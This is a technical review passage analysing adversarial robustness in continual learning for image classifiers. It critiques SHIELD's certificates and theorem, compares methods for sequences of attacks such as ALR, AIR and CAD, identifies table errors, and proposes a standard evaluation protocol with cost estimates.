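The table shows final average accuracy when the model is given the task identity. The number before each arrow is SHIELD's accuracy without Interval MixUp, and the number after it is SHIELD's accuracy with Interval MixUp. The last column repeats the DGP results of Ru and colleagues for comparison.

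| Benchmark | Training budget | AutoAttack budget | Clean | AutoAttack | DGP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 0.01 (2.6/255) | 20/255 | 93.58% → 97.96% | 80.91% → 80.08% | 81.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.01 (2.6/255) | 20/255 | 95.62% → 98.32% | 85.64% → 82.91% | 81.6% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 0.005 (1.3/255) | 2/255 | 64.24% → 67.45% | 60.91% → 63.08% | 36.6% |
| Split-miniImageNet | 2/255 | 2/255 | 59.52% → 62.67% | 56.22% → 57.90% | 32.1% |

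Interval MixUp raises clean accuracy on every benchmark, but it slightly lowers accuracy under AutoAttack on the two MNIST benchmarks. Its gain on Split-miniImageNet is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across two runs.

SHIELD's lead of about 26 points over DGP on the photographic benchmarks is much larger than any gain in the previous section, but most of it doesn't seem to come from the certified training. In an ablation on Split-CIFAR100, Krukowski and colleagues set κ to 1, which removes the interval term from the loss. The model still scored 56.58% under AutoAttack, 20 points above DGP, and the interval term added only 6.5 points. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet with 40 tasks, the undefended hypernetwork method HNET scored 46.37% and SHIELD 51.78%, each in a single run.

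The interval term may also reduce ordinary forgetting. The Split-CIFAR100 model lost 8.4 points of clean accuracy on earlier tasks without the term and 0.4 points with it. This may be because a classifier trained on boxes better tolerates small errors in its generated weights, but Krukowski and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Surprisingly, a model without the interval term lost only eight points of accuracy between clean images (64.55%) and AutoAttack. Either a budget of 2/255 is very mild for these classifiers or AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples. The results on Split-miniImageNet give some reason to suspect the attack. FGSM and AutoAttack apparently had the same budget there, yet SHIELD without Interval MixUp was less accurate under FGSM (53.08%) than under AutoAttack (56.22%). Krukowski and colleagues attribute low FGSM scores to a mismatch between training and attack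 budgets, but that can't explain this case because the training budget and both attack budgets are 2/255.

A certificate would be particularly useful here, because a weak attack can inflate accuracy under attack but has no effect on verified accuracy.

### At what budget did SHIELD's certificates hold?

Krukowski and colleagues plot verified accuracy on all four benchmarks after each task. They report that Interval MixUp gives much higher verified accuracy than standard IBP training, and that this verified accuracy is close to clean accuracy. The curves come from the best-performing models with a single random seed, and they give no table of values. They don't state the perturbation budget for which they verified the predictions, so the curves can't serve as a lower bound for the AutoAttack results.

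On Permuted MNIST, SHIELD with Interval MixUp had an accuracy of about 98% on clean inputs and 80% under AutoAttack with a budget of 20/255, so its verified accuracy at that budget can't exceed 80%. If verified accuracy closely matched clean accuracy, the certificates must have been for a smaller budget.

The budget used for verification is unstated, but the training budget is a natural guess. On the MNIST benchmarks, the training budget is 0.01, about an eighth of the AutoAttack budget, so certificates at that level would not cover most of the changes available to the attacker. On Split-CIFAR100, the attack budget is about 1.6 times the training budget. The two are equal only on Split-miniImageNet.

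A separate curve, given only for Permuted MNIST, shows verified accuracy after the final task at a range of budgets. This is the right way to present the result, but the curve has no printed values either.

The compact version of SHIELD would be a better candidate for certificates at the attack budget. Krukowski and colleagues trained it on the MNIST benchmarks with a budget of 25/255, slightly more than AutoAttack's 20/255. On Permuted MNIST it scored 88.43% under AutoAttack and 90.71% on clean images. The larger training budget probably explains much of its higher robustness and lower clean accuracy, although its classifier is also smaller. They calculated the curve only for the main version, so it is unknown how much of the 88.43% could be certified with IBP.

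### Does the theorem preserve certificates?

Krukowski and colleagues also present a theorem about when a certificate survives later training. For an image x with true class y, define the certified margin M as the lowest possible output for y minus the highest possible output for any other class, both calculated with IBP. The certificate holds if M is positive. Suppose later training changes the classifier's weights from θ to θ + h. According to the theorem, the certificate survives if

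$$M(x;\theta)>2\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\lVert f(x;\theta+h)-f(x;\theta)\rVert_\infty.$$

Δ is the largest change in any output. The true class's output can fall by at most Δ and a competing class's output can rise by at most Δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Δ. But this formula measures Δ only at the unaltered image, while the certificate covers every image in the box.

The two-input classifier is a counterexample. With a budget of 0.25, the update from (1, 0) to (1, 5) lowers its worst-case "yes" score on the old input from 0.75 to −0.5. If the "no" score is always 0, M is 0.75 before the update. The score on the unaltered input doesn't change, so Δ is zero and the condition holds, but the old input is no longer certified or robust.

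The proof in the supplement doesn't fix this. Its first step correctly shows that the new output on x lies within the old IBP range, widened by Δ at each end. The next step assumes without justification that the new IBP bounds also move by at most Δ, and the proof never bounds the change at other points in the box. For the two-input classifier, this assumption would require −0.5 to be at least 0.75.

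One fix is to define Δ as the largest change in any output over the whole box. If M is greater than twice that value, the true class still has the highest output everywhere in the box, so the image remains robust. IBP may still fail to certify it, because the new weights can make the bounds looser. To preserve the IBP certificate as well, the condition would have to limit the change in the IBP bounds.

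Both conditions are hard to check without the old images. For a classifier with one linear layer, a limit on the change in weights would be enough. If pixel values stay between 0 and 1, a weight change Δw can alter an output by at most ‖Δw‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. SHIELD's penalty could help keep this sum small. In a deep network, a similar limit would have to account for every layer and could quickly become too loose to be useful.

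Krukowski and colleagues tested their condition on images that had a certificate when the model learned the task. After the final task, 97.70% of these images satisfied it on Permuted MNIST, 95.63% on Rotated MNIST and 99.00% on Split-CIFAR100. The researchers describe these figures as the percentage of samples that remain robustly classified, but they calculated them using the same Δ at the unaltered image. The figures therefore show that clean outputs changed little compared with the certified margins, but not how many certificates remained valid.

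A direct count would have been easy, because calculating Δ already requires running the old images through the final classifier, and IBP would need only about two passes to recompute their certificates. The curves of verified accuracy after each task are better evidence of preservation than the theorem, because each point uses bounds for the model at that stage. Their main weakness is the missing budget.

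### Certificates when the task is unknown

In the class-incremental setting, SHIELD uses the classifier with the most certain prediction, measured by its entropy (lower means more certain). A prediction counts as correct only if both the task and the class are right. The supplement compares SHIELD with HNET:

| Benchmark | SHIELD, clean | SHIELD, AutoAttack | HNET, clean | HNET, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
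| Permuted MNIST | 97.46% | 79.76% | 93.97% | 3.96% |
| Rotated MNIST | 42.32% | 36.90% | 38.64% | 7.77% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 23.11% | 15.17% | 21.15% | 10.57% |
| Split-miniImageNet | 19.16% | 12.66% | 12.84% | 2.06% |

Choosing the right classifier is easy on Permuted MNIST, probably because digits shuffled in the wrong way look like noise to the other classifiers. Neighbouring tasks on Rotated MNIST look much more alike, and a correct digit counts as a mistake if it comes from the classifier for the wrong angle. On Split-CIFAR100, clean accuracy falls from 67.45% when the task is known to 23.11% when it isn't, so choosing the wrong task causes most of the errors even without an attack.

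The AutoAttack scores may also be too high. On Split-miniImageNet, FGSM left 9.53% accuracy, again less than AutoAttack with apparently the same budget.

Krukowski and colleagues claim substantial certified robustness in this setting, but the table contains only accuracy under attack. Their definition of a certificate covers the outputs of one classifier, not the choice between classifiers. Suppose the right classifier gives its two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, while a wrong classifier gives 0.85 and 0.15. Their entropies are 0.33 and 0.42, and SHIELD chooses the right classifier because its entropy is lower. If an attacker moves the wrong classifier's probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, its entropy falls to 0.20 and SHIELD chooses it, even if the right classifier's output hasn't changed. A class-incremental certificate would also have to prove that the right classifier has the lowest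 entropy for every image in the box.

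## What changes when new kinds of attack arrive instead of new classes?

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) treat each attack as a task in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Forgetting then means that accuracy under an earlier attack falls after the model trains on a later one. Their example is a company that deploys an image classifier able to resist every attack the company knows about. Researchers later publish an attack that fools the classifier, and the company has to update it without weakening the old protection.

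In these studies, a "new attack" can be either a new way to search the same set of permitted changes or a way to make changes that the old budget didn't allow. FGSM and PGD with a budget of 8/255 search the same box around an image, so a model that resisted every change in the box would resist both, along with any later method that searches it. StAdv, which moves pixels to slightly different positions, and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours, can make changes outside that box, so robustness within it doesn't guarantee robustness against either.

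Scores for new attacks can't be compared with scores for new classes. On CIFAR10, the model trains on all ten classes at every stage, so it never has to tell apart classes that it learned separately. Dai and colleagues' model starts with about 51% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, far more than any class-incremental learner described so far had at the end of its sequence. Each column of the accuracy matrix now covers the same test images under a different attack. Because some attacks resemble each other, training on one can restore robustness to another.

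### Average and union accuracy

Average accuracy is now the mean of the model's accuracies under the different attacks. Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. AutoAttack combines its four components in the same way, but here the attacks can have different kinds of budget. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it can be far below the average. One of Dai and colleagues' models finished with an average of 46.0% and a union accuracy of 10.7%, mainly because it resisted StAdv on only 11.9% of images. Union accuracy is the relevant figure when an attacker can choose among all the known methods. Class-based tasks have no equivalent measure across tasks, because each task has its own test images.

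### Limiting how far an attack can move the outputs

In continual robust training, the defender first trains a model against the known attacks and then fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears. Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both stages, which they call adversarial l2 regularisation (ALR):

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

h(x) is the list of the model's raw outputs for image x, and C(x) is the set of images that the attack may produce from it. The penalty is the greatest distance the attack can move the outputs, averaged over the images. To save time, the training program estimates it with a single search step. ALR resembles TRADES, but it measures the distance between raw outputs, while TRADES compares probabilities.

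The justification starts from a simple geometric fact. If one attack can move an image's outputs by at most 1 and another by at most 2, the outputs under the two attacks are at most 3 apart. If the loss changes by no more than M per unit of distance, the two losses differ by at most 3M. For a sample of n images, this gives

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\ \le\ M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D,$$

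where d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances the two attacks can produce, and D is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as n grows. The same expression limits the gap between the loss on unaltered images and the loss under the worse of the two attacks.

The theorem limits the gap between the losses under two attacks but not the losses themselves, so a useless model that gives identical outputs for every image would have no gap. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also compares two attacks on the same weights, whereas forgetting concerns one attack before and after the weights change. And until the second attack is known, training can reduce only d₁. In their experiments, though, reducing d₁ by adding the penalty to training on l-infinity attacks raised accuracy under StAdv, an attack the model hadn't seen, from 14.9% to 34.8%.

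### Fine-tuning or training again from scratch

On CIFAR10, one sequence starts with l-infinity attacks (budget 8/255) and then adds StAdv, ReColor and l2 attacks. The l2 attacks limit the total length of the change to 0.5. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) per new attack and compared the results with training from scratch for 100 epochs on all the attacks known at that stage.

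Three ways of choosing the training attack were tested. The program can use only the newest attack. It can sample one known attack per batch, favouring those that currently cause the most errors. It can also run every known attack on each image and train on the worst result. The last column below totals the initial training and all three updates.

| Training | Average | Union | Hours, last update | Hours, whole sequence |
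|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 54.2% | 37.4% | 55.5 | 134.0 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 54.3% | 30.8% | 12.4 | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning, newest attack only | 46.0% | 10.7% | 4.1 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks | 56.5% | 36.8% | 6.0 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuning, sampled attacks with ALR | 58.9% | 40.0% | 8.3 | 35.1 |
| Fine-tuning, worst attack per image | 57.7% | 41.2% | 19.7 | 53.9 |

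Fine-tuning with ALR beat the best model trained from scratch on both measures, and its last update took about a seventh of the time. The real difference in time is probably larger, because the hours for training from scratch count only the epochs up to the best result, while the hours for fine-tuning cover all 25 epochs.

However, fine-tuning on the worst attack without ALR gave a slightly higher union accuracy. A shorter version, with 10 epochs per attack, did better still at 41.5% and took 26.1 hours for the whole sequence. So ALR gives the best average accuracy in this sequence, but not the best union accuracy. Dai and colleagues don't report variation between training runs for these figures, so a difference of one or two points may not mean much.

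Models trained only on the newest attack, without replay, quickly lost robustness to earlier ones. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks fell from 51.4% to 31.3% after training on StAdv, and accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.9% to 13.4% after training on ReColor. Training on l2 attacks then raised l-infinity accuracy from 33.9% to 42.7%, probably because both attacks make small changes to pixel values.

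The advantage over training from scratch didn't extend to the other datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning with ALR reached a union accuracy of 44.6% in a sequence that began with l2 attacks, while training from scratch on the worst attack reached 55.3%. On CIFAR100, ALR generally didn't improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

### AIR: replay without the old attack images

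In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) assume that the defender can't keep the adversarial images from earlier attacks, for privacy reasons for example. Their method, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), makes substitutes for them from the current attack's images.

AIR makes two kinds of substitute. For isotropic replay, the program adds random noise to an attacked image, then rotates, crops, flips or partly erases it. This breaks up the pattern the attack created but leaves the object recognisable. For anisotropic replay, it blends two attacked images, with each contributing between 30% and 70%. Knowledge distillation then trains the new model to match the previous one's outputs on both kinds. A further term encourages it to give the same outputs for an attacked image and its noisy version. The full loss is

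$$L=L_{\text{AT}}+\lambda_{1}\,(L_{\text{IR}}+L_{\text{AR}})+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{reg}},$$

where the first term is adversarial training on the new attack, the next two are the isotropic and anisotropic replay losses, and the last is the agreement term.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 at the end of two sequences. Feature extraction normally means freezing the network and retraining only its output layer. Joint training uses all the attacks at once.

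| Sequence | Tested on | Plain adversarial training | Feature extraction | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, FGSM | PGD | 17.1% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| PGD, FGSM | FGSM | 60.2% | 44.5% | 52.3% | 49.8% |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | PGD | 21.9% | 44.4% | 42.4% | 44.4% |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | FGSM | 36.8% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| PGD, FGSM, unaltered | Unaltered images | 84.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 70.6% |

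AIR prevents most of the forgetting and performs close to joint training, or slightly better. But the sequences have only two or three steps, and the main ones never contain more than two attacks because Zhou and Hua count unaltered images as a task.

Those two attacks also search the same box. After plain training on PGD and then FGSM, the model scored 60.2% under FGSM and 17.1% under PGD with the same budget. Its true robust accuracy for that budget is therefore at most 17.1%, and the 60.2% shows only that it resists a one-step search. A model trained on PGD already has some protection against FGSM, which is probably why freezing its features works about as well as AIR in the longer sequence. AIR has a clearer advantage when the order is reversed. After training on unaltered images, then FGSM, then PGD, AIR scored 75.8% on unaltered images and the model with frozen features scored 38.0%.

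Zhou and Hua didn't use AutoAttack because, they say, it is an evaluation tool and nobody has designed a training method for it. That is a reason to leave it out of the training sequence, but it would still have been useful for testing the finished models.

### Learning an attack from a few examples

A defender may have only a few images from a new attack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) allows ten per class. Its system, CAD, keeps the original undefended classifier and adds a second one for attacked images. A small network sets the weight given to each classifier's output.

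The second classifier adds a new class for each combination of original class and attack, such as a cat altered by the third attack. After nine attacks on CIFAR10, it has 90 outputs, and any of the nine cat outputs counts as "cat". CAD freezes the feature layers after the first attack and stores only one average feature vector for each class and attack, so it needs no old images.

Over a sequence of nine attacks, CAD's average accuracy on the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%, while EWC's ended at 22.2%. A version of CAD with plentiful examples and a separate defence model for each attack ended at 95.2%, so much of the decline comes from the limits on data and memory. The average doesn't separate forgetting from difficulty in learning a new attack from so few images.

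These accuracies are high partly because the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The attacks target the original classifier, and the altered images stay the same however much the second classifier changes. An attacker who knew about the system could attack both classifiers together, or try to make the small network rely on the wrong one.

### A separate router for each attack

Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, store part of what their system learns about each attack in separate weights. They freeze CLIP, a large pretrained image-and-text model, and add small trainable modules called experts, which are shared across all attacks. Each attack has its own router, which chooses and weights the experts for each image. Test images aren't labelled by attack, so another network chooses the router. To train that network without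 old images, the system stores the mean and covariance of each earlier attack's features and generates artificial features from them.

On ImageNet-1K, the researchers trained the model on FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, AutoAttack and DeepFool in sequence. It finished with 70.3% accuracy on unaltered images and between 67.4% and 69.8% under the five attacks. Accuracy was slightly higher under AutoAttack (68.5%) than under PGD (67.4%), apparently with the same budget of 8/255. The published description doesn't make clear whether the researchers reran AutoAttack against the finished model. If they used images made earlier, the AutoAttack score may mostly show that the model had learned that attack's patterns.

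Their union accuracy may also be unreliable. After a sequence of l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, the routing method's union accuracy was 38.21%, the same as its accuracy under l1 attacks. The two figures also match for all six competing methods. This would be correct only if every image that survived the l1 attack also survived the other two. Wang and colleagues more likely reported the lowest of the three accuracies, which is only an upper limit on the union. In Dai and colleagues' run with ALR, the union accuracy was 40.0%, below the lowest single accuracy of 43.3%.

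### Old data, strong attacks and sequences that change both

In both settings, robustness fades when training changes the weights, and repeating earlier material helps. The settings differ in how much the defender can repeat. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender still knows how to run an old attack after learning a new one. With the original training images and labels, the defender can make as many adversarial examples of the old attack as computing resources allow. In class-incremental learning, most of the old images are gone, so the defender can't make adversarial examples from them even if the attack is known.

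Even AIR, which stores no images from old attacks, has labelled examples of every class from the current attack. This probably helps explain why AIR can match joint training on CIFAR10, while the class-incremental methods remain far below that level.

The choice of a strong test attack also changes. When new classes arrive, a tester can train the model with PGD and test it with AutoAttack. When the tasks are attacks, the model trains on the same attacks later used to test it. If those attacks share one budget, a convincing test needs a strong attack from outside the sequence, run against the final weights. If they allow different kinds of change to the input, each kind needs its own strong search. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the l-infinity and l2 budgets but 20-step searches for StAdv and ReColor, so their union accuracies are upper limits on the true values, and how close they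 are depends on how good those searches were.

None of these four studies adds new classes along with new attacks. CAD's images show the same ten kinds of object throughout, although its 90 outputs make it look like a class-incremental problem. Dai and colleagues suggest extending their setting to several tasks in future work. With five groups of classes and four attacks, such a test would produce 20 accuracies at the end of the sequence. If the model learned cats before StAdv appeared, the defender would also have to protect it against StAdv on cats, perhaps with only a few cat images left to train on.

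## Are published results comparable, and what would a standard test require?

Published scores on Split-CIFAR100, with the task known, don't show which of two purpose-built methods is more robust, because the methods were tested under different conditions. DGP, from Ru and colleagues, scored 36.6% under AutoAttack, and calibrated replay, from Mi and colleagues, scored 35.4%. Calibrated replay was tested with four times the perturbation budget, but it could store 2,000 old images, while DGP stored none.

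| Study and method | AutoAttack | Budget | Network | Separate for each task | Images stored | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues, DGP | 36.6% | 2/255 | AlexNet | First and last layers | 0 | 5 |
| Krukowski and colleagues, SHIELD with Interval MixUp | 63.1% | 2/255 | Slimmed-down AlexNet | All weights, generated from the task's embedding | 0 | 2 |
| Mi and colleagues, calibrated replay with TRADES | 35.4% | 8/255 | ResNet18 | Outputs only | 2,000 | 3 |

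Even the first two rows, which share a budget, may not describe the same tasks. Both groups divided the 100 classes into ten tasks at random, so their tasks contain different classes unless they used the same random seed. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the methods usually share the same budget, network and data.

### Two columns that may have the wrong labels

In Ru and colleagues' Split-CIFAR100 table, accuracy is higher under FGSM (46.5% for plain sequential training) than on unaltered images (19.4%). Krukowski and colleagues assumed that this was a mistake and swapped the two accuracy columns when they copied the results. They explain the swap in a note in their supplement, but cite no correction from Ru and colleagues and don't mention the change in the caption of their main results table.

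Some evidence suggests the columns were swapped. Swapping them back puts the just-learned accuracies for plain training in the expected order: 69.0% on unaltered images, 63.5% under FGSM, 53.3% under PGD and 50.8% under AutoAttack. FGSM also lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks, so a labelling error in one set of results seems more likely than a bug in the attack.

The original paper's text is evidence against the exchange. Ru and colleagues write that DGP classifies unaltered Split-CIFAR100 images slightly less well than GPM, and they suggest a reason. DGP does score lower with their own labels (48.0% against 53.7%), but it scores higher after the exchange (67.2% against 58.2%). If the labels are wrong, they were already wrong when the researchers interpreted their results. The exchange still seems more likely to be right, but only the original models or result files could settle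 the question. Running the saved models on unaltered images, without any attack, would be enough.

Depending on the answer, DGP's clean accuracy is either 5.7 points below GPM's or 9 points above it. In the second case, both methods reach 72.6% on newly learned tasks, so there is no loss of learning ability for Ru and colleagues to explain. Similarly, the clean accuracy of SHIELD with Interval MixUp, 67.45%, is either 19 points above DGP's or practically level with it. The answer doesn't affect the AutoAttack and PGD columns, so the robustness rankings stand.

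The copied table has a further problem. Krukowski and colleagues exchanged the accuracies but left the backward-transfer column as it was, so each accuracy now stands beside a value that belongs to the other column. The identity for just-learned accuracy makes the mismatch visible:

| Method | Original labels | Accuracy and backward transfer both exchanged | Only accuracy exchanged, as in the copy |
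|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.5% | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| EWC | 62.0% | 70.3% | 88.3% |
| GEM | 59.4% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| GPM | 62.7% | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DGP | 59.7% | 72.6% | 78.9% |

These are the clean accuracies that each version of the table implies for newly learned tasks. The first two versions give similar values for all five methods, which is plausible for the same network learning the same tasks. In the copy, the values range from 67% to 91%, and plain training and EWC appear to learn new tasks much better than GEM, GPM and DGP. Forgetting calculated from the copied table would be wrong for every baseline.

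### Backward transfer in two different units

For Rotated MNIST, as for Split-CIFAR100, the identity shows that SHIELD's own backward transfers are in percentage points, while the baselines in the same column are fractions. SHIELD's average clean accuracy on Rotated MNIST is 98.32%, so reading its backward transfer of −0.08 as a fraction would imply an impossible 105.5% accuracy on newly learned tasks.

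The identity can't always show whether backward transfer is reported as a fraction or in percentage points. On Split-miniImageNet, SHIELD with Interval MixUp has an average accuracy of 62.67% and a backward transfer of −0.18. If −0.18 is a fraction, the just-learned accuracy is 78.9%, which is possible. The unit becomes clear only from another table in the supplement, where Krukowski and colleagues report −7.33 for a variant on the same benchmark, which can't be a fraction.

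The mixed units seem to have misled the researchers. They describe SHIELD's backward transfer on Split-CIFAR100 as slightly below that of GPM and DGP, which fits the printed values of −0.34, −0.10 and −0.13. But in the same units, SHIELD lost about a third of a point, while the printed values for GPM and DGP mean losses of 10 and 13 points. If their backward transfers were exchanged as well, those losses would be 16 and 6 points, still far more than SHIELD's.

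It is unclear where the backward transfer values for the Split-miniImageNet baselines come from. Ru and colleagues didn't calculate backward transfer on this dataset, but Krukowski and colleagues report a value for each of the eight methods. Their supplement attributes the baseline results to a figure in the original paper, but that figure shows average accuracy after each task, which isn't enough to calculate backward transfer.

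Two models can have the same average curve but different backward transfer. Suppose both score 80% after the first task and average 60% across both tasks after the second. One may now score 40% on the first task and 80% on the second, a backward transfer of −40 points, while the other scores 70% and 50%, a backward transfer of −10 points.

### Copied baselines, tuning and small numbers of runs

Krukowski and colleagues trained SHIELD themselves but took the results for GPM, DGP and the other baselines from the earlier paper by Ru and colleagues. This saves a lot of computation, but any difference in set-up can help or hurt SHIELD in the comparison. For Split-CIFAR100, Krukowski and colleagues removed dropout, added biases, used much smaller fully connected layers, and trained for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser. Ru and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with ordinary stochastic gradient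 descent.

Model size, at least, doesn't explain SHIELD's lead. A compact version with 5.6 million trainable weights, against 5.5 million for the baselines, scored 54.55% under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR100, 18 points above DGP. Its clean accuracy was 59.36%, which is better or worse than DGP's depending on which column labels are right.

Tuning may matter more. The search grid that Krukowski and colleagues list for Split-CIFAR100 has 2,160 combinations of settings, including those for Interval MixUp, but they don't report how many they tried. The copied baselines kept the settings Ru and colleagues had chosen, such as a single EWC penalty strength for all four benchmarks.

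The description of the validation data also needs correcting. The supplement gives 500 validation images per class for Split-CIFAR100, but the dataset has only 500 training images per class, so none would remain for training. The researchers probably meant 500 per task. If 500 per class is correct, the validation images must have overlapped with the training or test images, and overlap with the test images would make the test scores too high.

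SHIELD's AutoAttack scores come from only two training runs. On Split-miniImageNet, the result with Interval MixUp is 57.9% with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, so the two runs were probably about 4.4 points apart. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of n runs with standard deviation s is

$$\bar{x}\ \pm\ t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With two runs, the critical t value is 12.7 and the interval extends about 28 points on either side of the mean. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the critical value is 2.8 and the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way. SHIELD's lead over DGP on this benchmark is 26 points, so it is probably real, but two runs are too few to estimate its size well.

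SHIELD's comparison with AIR, the method for sequences of attacks, has similar weaknesses. Krukowski and colleagues copied AIR's CIFAR100 results and used a smaller version of AIR's network for SHIELD. Under PGD, SHIELD scored 27.8% and AIR 23.0%, but the joint-training result labelled "upper bound" was only 21.3%, so either joint training worked poorly with those settings or the label is wrong.

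### What RobustBench standardises

Researchers already have a common test for fixed models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced RobustBench in 2021 as a public leaderboard with a library of trained models. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR10, it uses the same test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for every model, and runs AutoAttack on each one. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard can show the lower score. It excludes some kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as those whose outputs vary randomly.

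None of the studies compared here used an equivalent for a sequence of tasks. Ru and colleagues did run four of their baselines (SI, EWC, GEM and A-GEM) through Avalanche, a shared software library for continual learning. This makes the training methods easier to reproduce but doesn't standardise the attacks or their budgets.

A benchmark for sequences would need the model's weights from every stage, along with the order of the tasks and the classes in each. Submitting only the final model to a leaderboard like RobustBench would not be enough, because the final weights give only the bottom row of the accuracy matrix.

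### A minimum protocol for a sequence of tasks

Each of these requirements would prevent at least one of the faults described above or in earlier sections.

1. Set the budgets before training any model, and use the same ones for every attack and method. The main budget for CIFAR images should be 8/255, so that results can be set beside those for fixed models. Results at 2/255 and 4/255 are also necessary, because a test on which every method fails can't rank them.
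2. After every task, run AutoAttack on all the tasks learned so far, along with an adaptive attack designed for the method. Count an image as robust only if it survives both. The attacks must use exactly the outputs that the score compares, which means only the current task's classes in the task-incremental setting. For tasks with fewer than four classes, AutoAttack needs a substitute for its DLR loss, and everyone should use the same one.
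3. Publish the full clean and robust matrices as data files, with every entry in per cent. Readers can then calculate any summary measure themselves, and exchanged columns or mixed units are much easier to detect.
4. Report both defended baselines. The diagonal of the matrix gives the just-learned baseline. For the other, train a joint model with the same network, defence and data augmentation. When the task is known, add a separate network for each task, since this simple solution forgets nothing.
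5. Test in both the task-incremental and the class-incremental setting. Mi and colleagues do this by giving the network outputs for all classes from the start and scoring the same model in two ways. DGP as published has a separate first layer for each task, so it can't process an image without knowing the task. A table should state this openly instead of leaving the column out.
6. Use at least five runs, each with a different task order and random seed. With ten tasks, starting each run two places later in the same circular order puts every task in five different positions. Publish the class lists, so that other groups can train on the same tasks.
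7. Rerun the baselines under the same conditions, with the same amount of tuning for each method, and choose settings on validation images that are in neither the training set nor the test set.

The protocol covers sequences of new classes. To cover sequences of new attacks, it would also need to measure union accuracy and include a strong search for adversarial examples under each type of perturbation.

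### What the test would cost

A full ten-task matrix has 55 task evaluations. Split-CIFAR100 has 1,000 test images per task, so the full matrix requires attacks on 55,000 images, 5.5 times as many as testing a fixed model once on all 10,000 test images.

The compute needed per image depends on how robust the model is, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its components succeeds. With the standard settings, an image that survives every component takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes. A gradient step takes roughly as long as three forward passes, so this equals about 3,600 gradient steps. If 30% of the 55,000 images survive, the full matrix takes the equivalent of about 59 million gradient steps.

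For comparison, replay with adversarial training on 50,000 images takes about 52 million gradient steps, given 50 passes through the data, a ten-step attack on each image, and as many stored images as new ones in each batch after the first task. Testing one run in one setting therefore takes about as much computation as training it. The class-incremental test would usually take less, because fewer images survive.

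The number of evaluations grows quickly once the other requirements are added:

| Plan for one method at one budget | Task evaluations | Images attacked on Split-CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, one setting, one run | 55 | 55,000 |
| AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, both settings, one run | 220 | 220,000 |
| The same with five runs | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |
| The same, with the full matrix for one run and only the diagonal and bottom row for the other four | 524 | 524,000 |

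The last plan cuts the work by more than half and still gives average accuracy, backward transfer and the just-learned baseline for every run. It loses some detail about when robustness disappeared, which the one full matrix can partly supply. Testing the two smaller budgets would add computation, but a tester can limit this by starting at 2/255 and skipping images that have already failed when moving on to 4/255 and 8/255.

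Permuted and Rotated MNIST would take ten times as much computation per matrix as Split-CIFAR100, because every task uses all 10,000 test images. Using a fixed sample of 1,000 images per task would remove the difference, with a standard error of about half a percentage point on the final average. A ResNet18's weights take up about 45 megabytes, so the models from all ten stages of a run fit into less than half a gigabyte. Saving them would let other researchers test them later with stronger attacks, without retraining.
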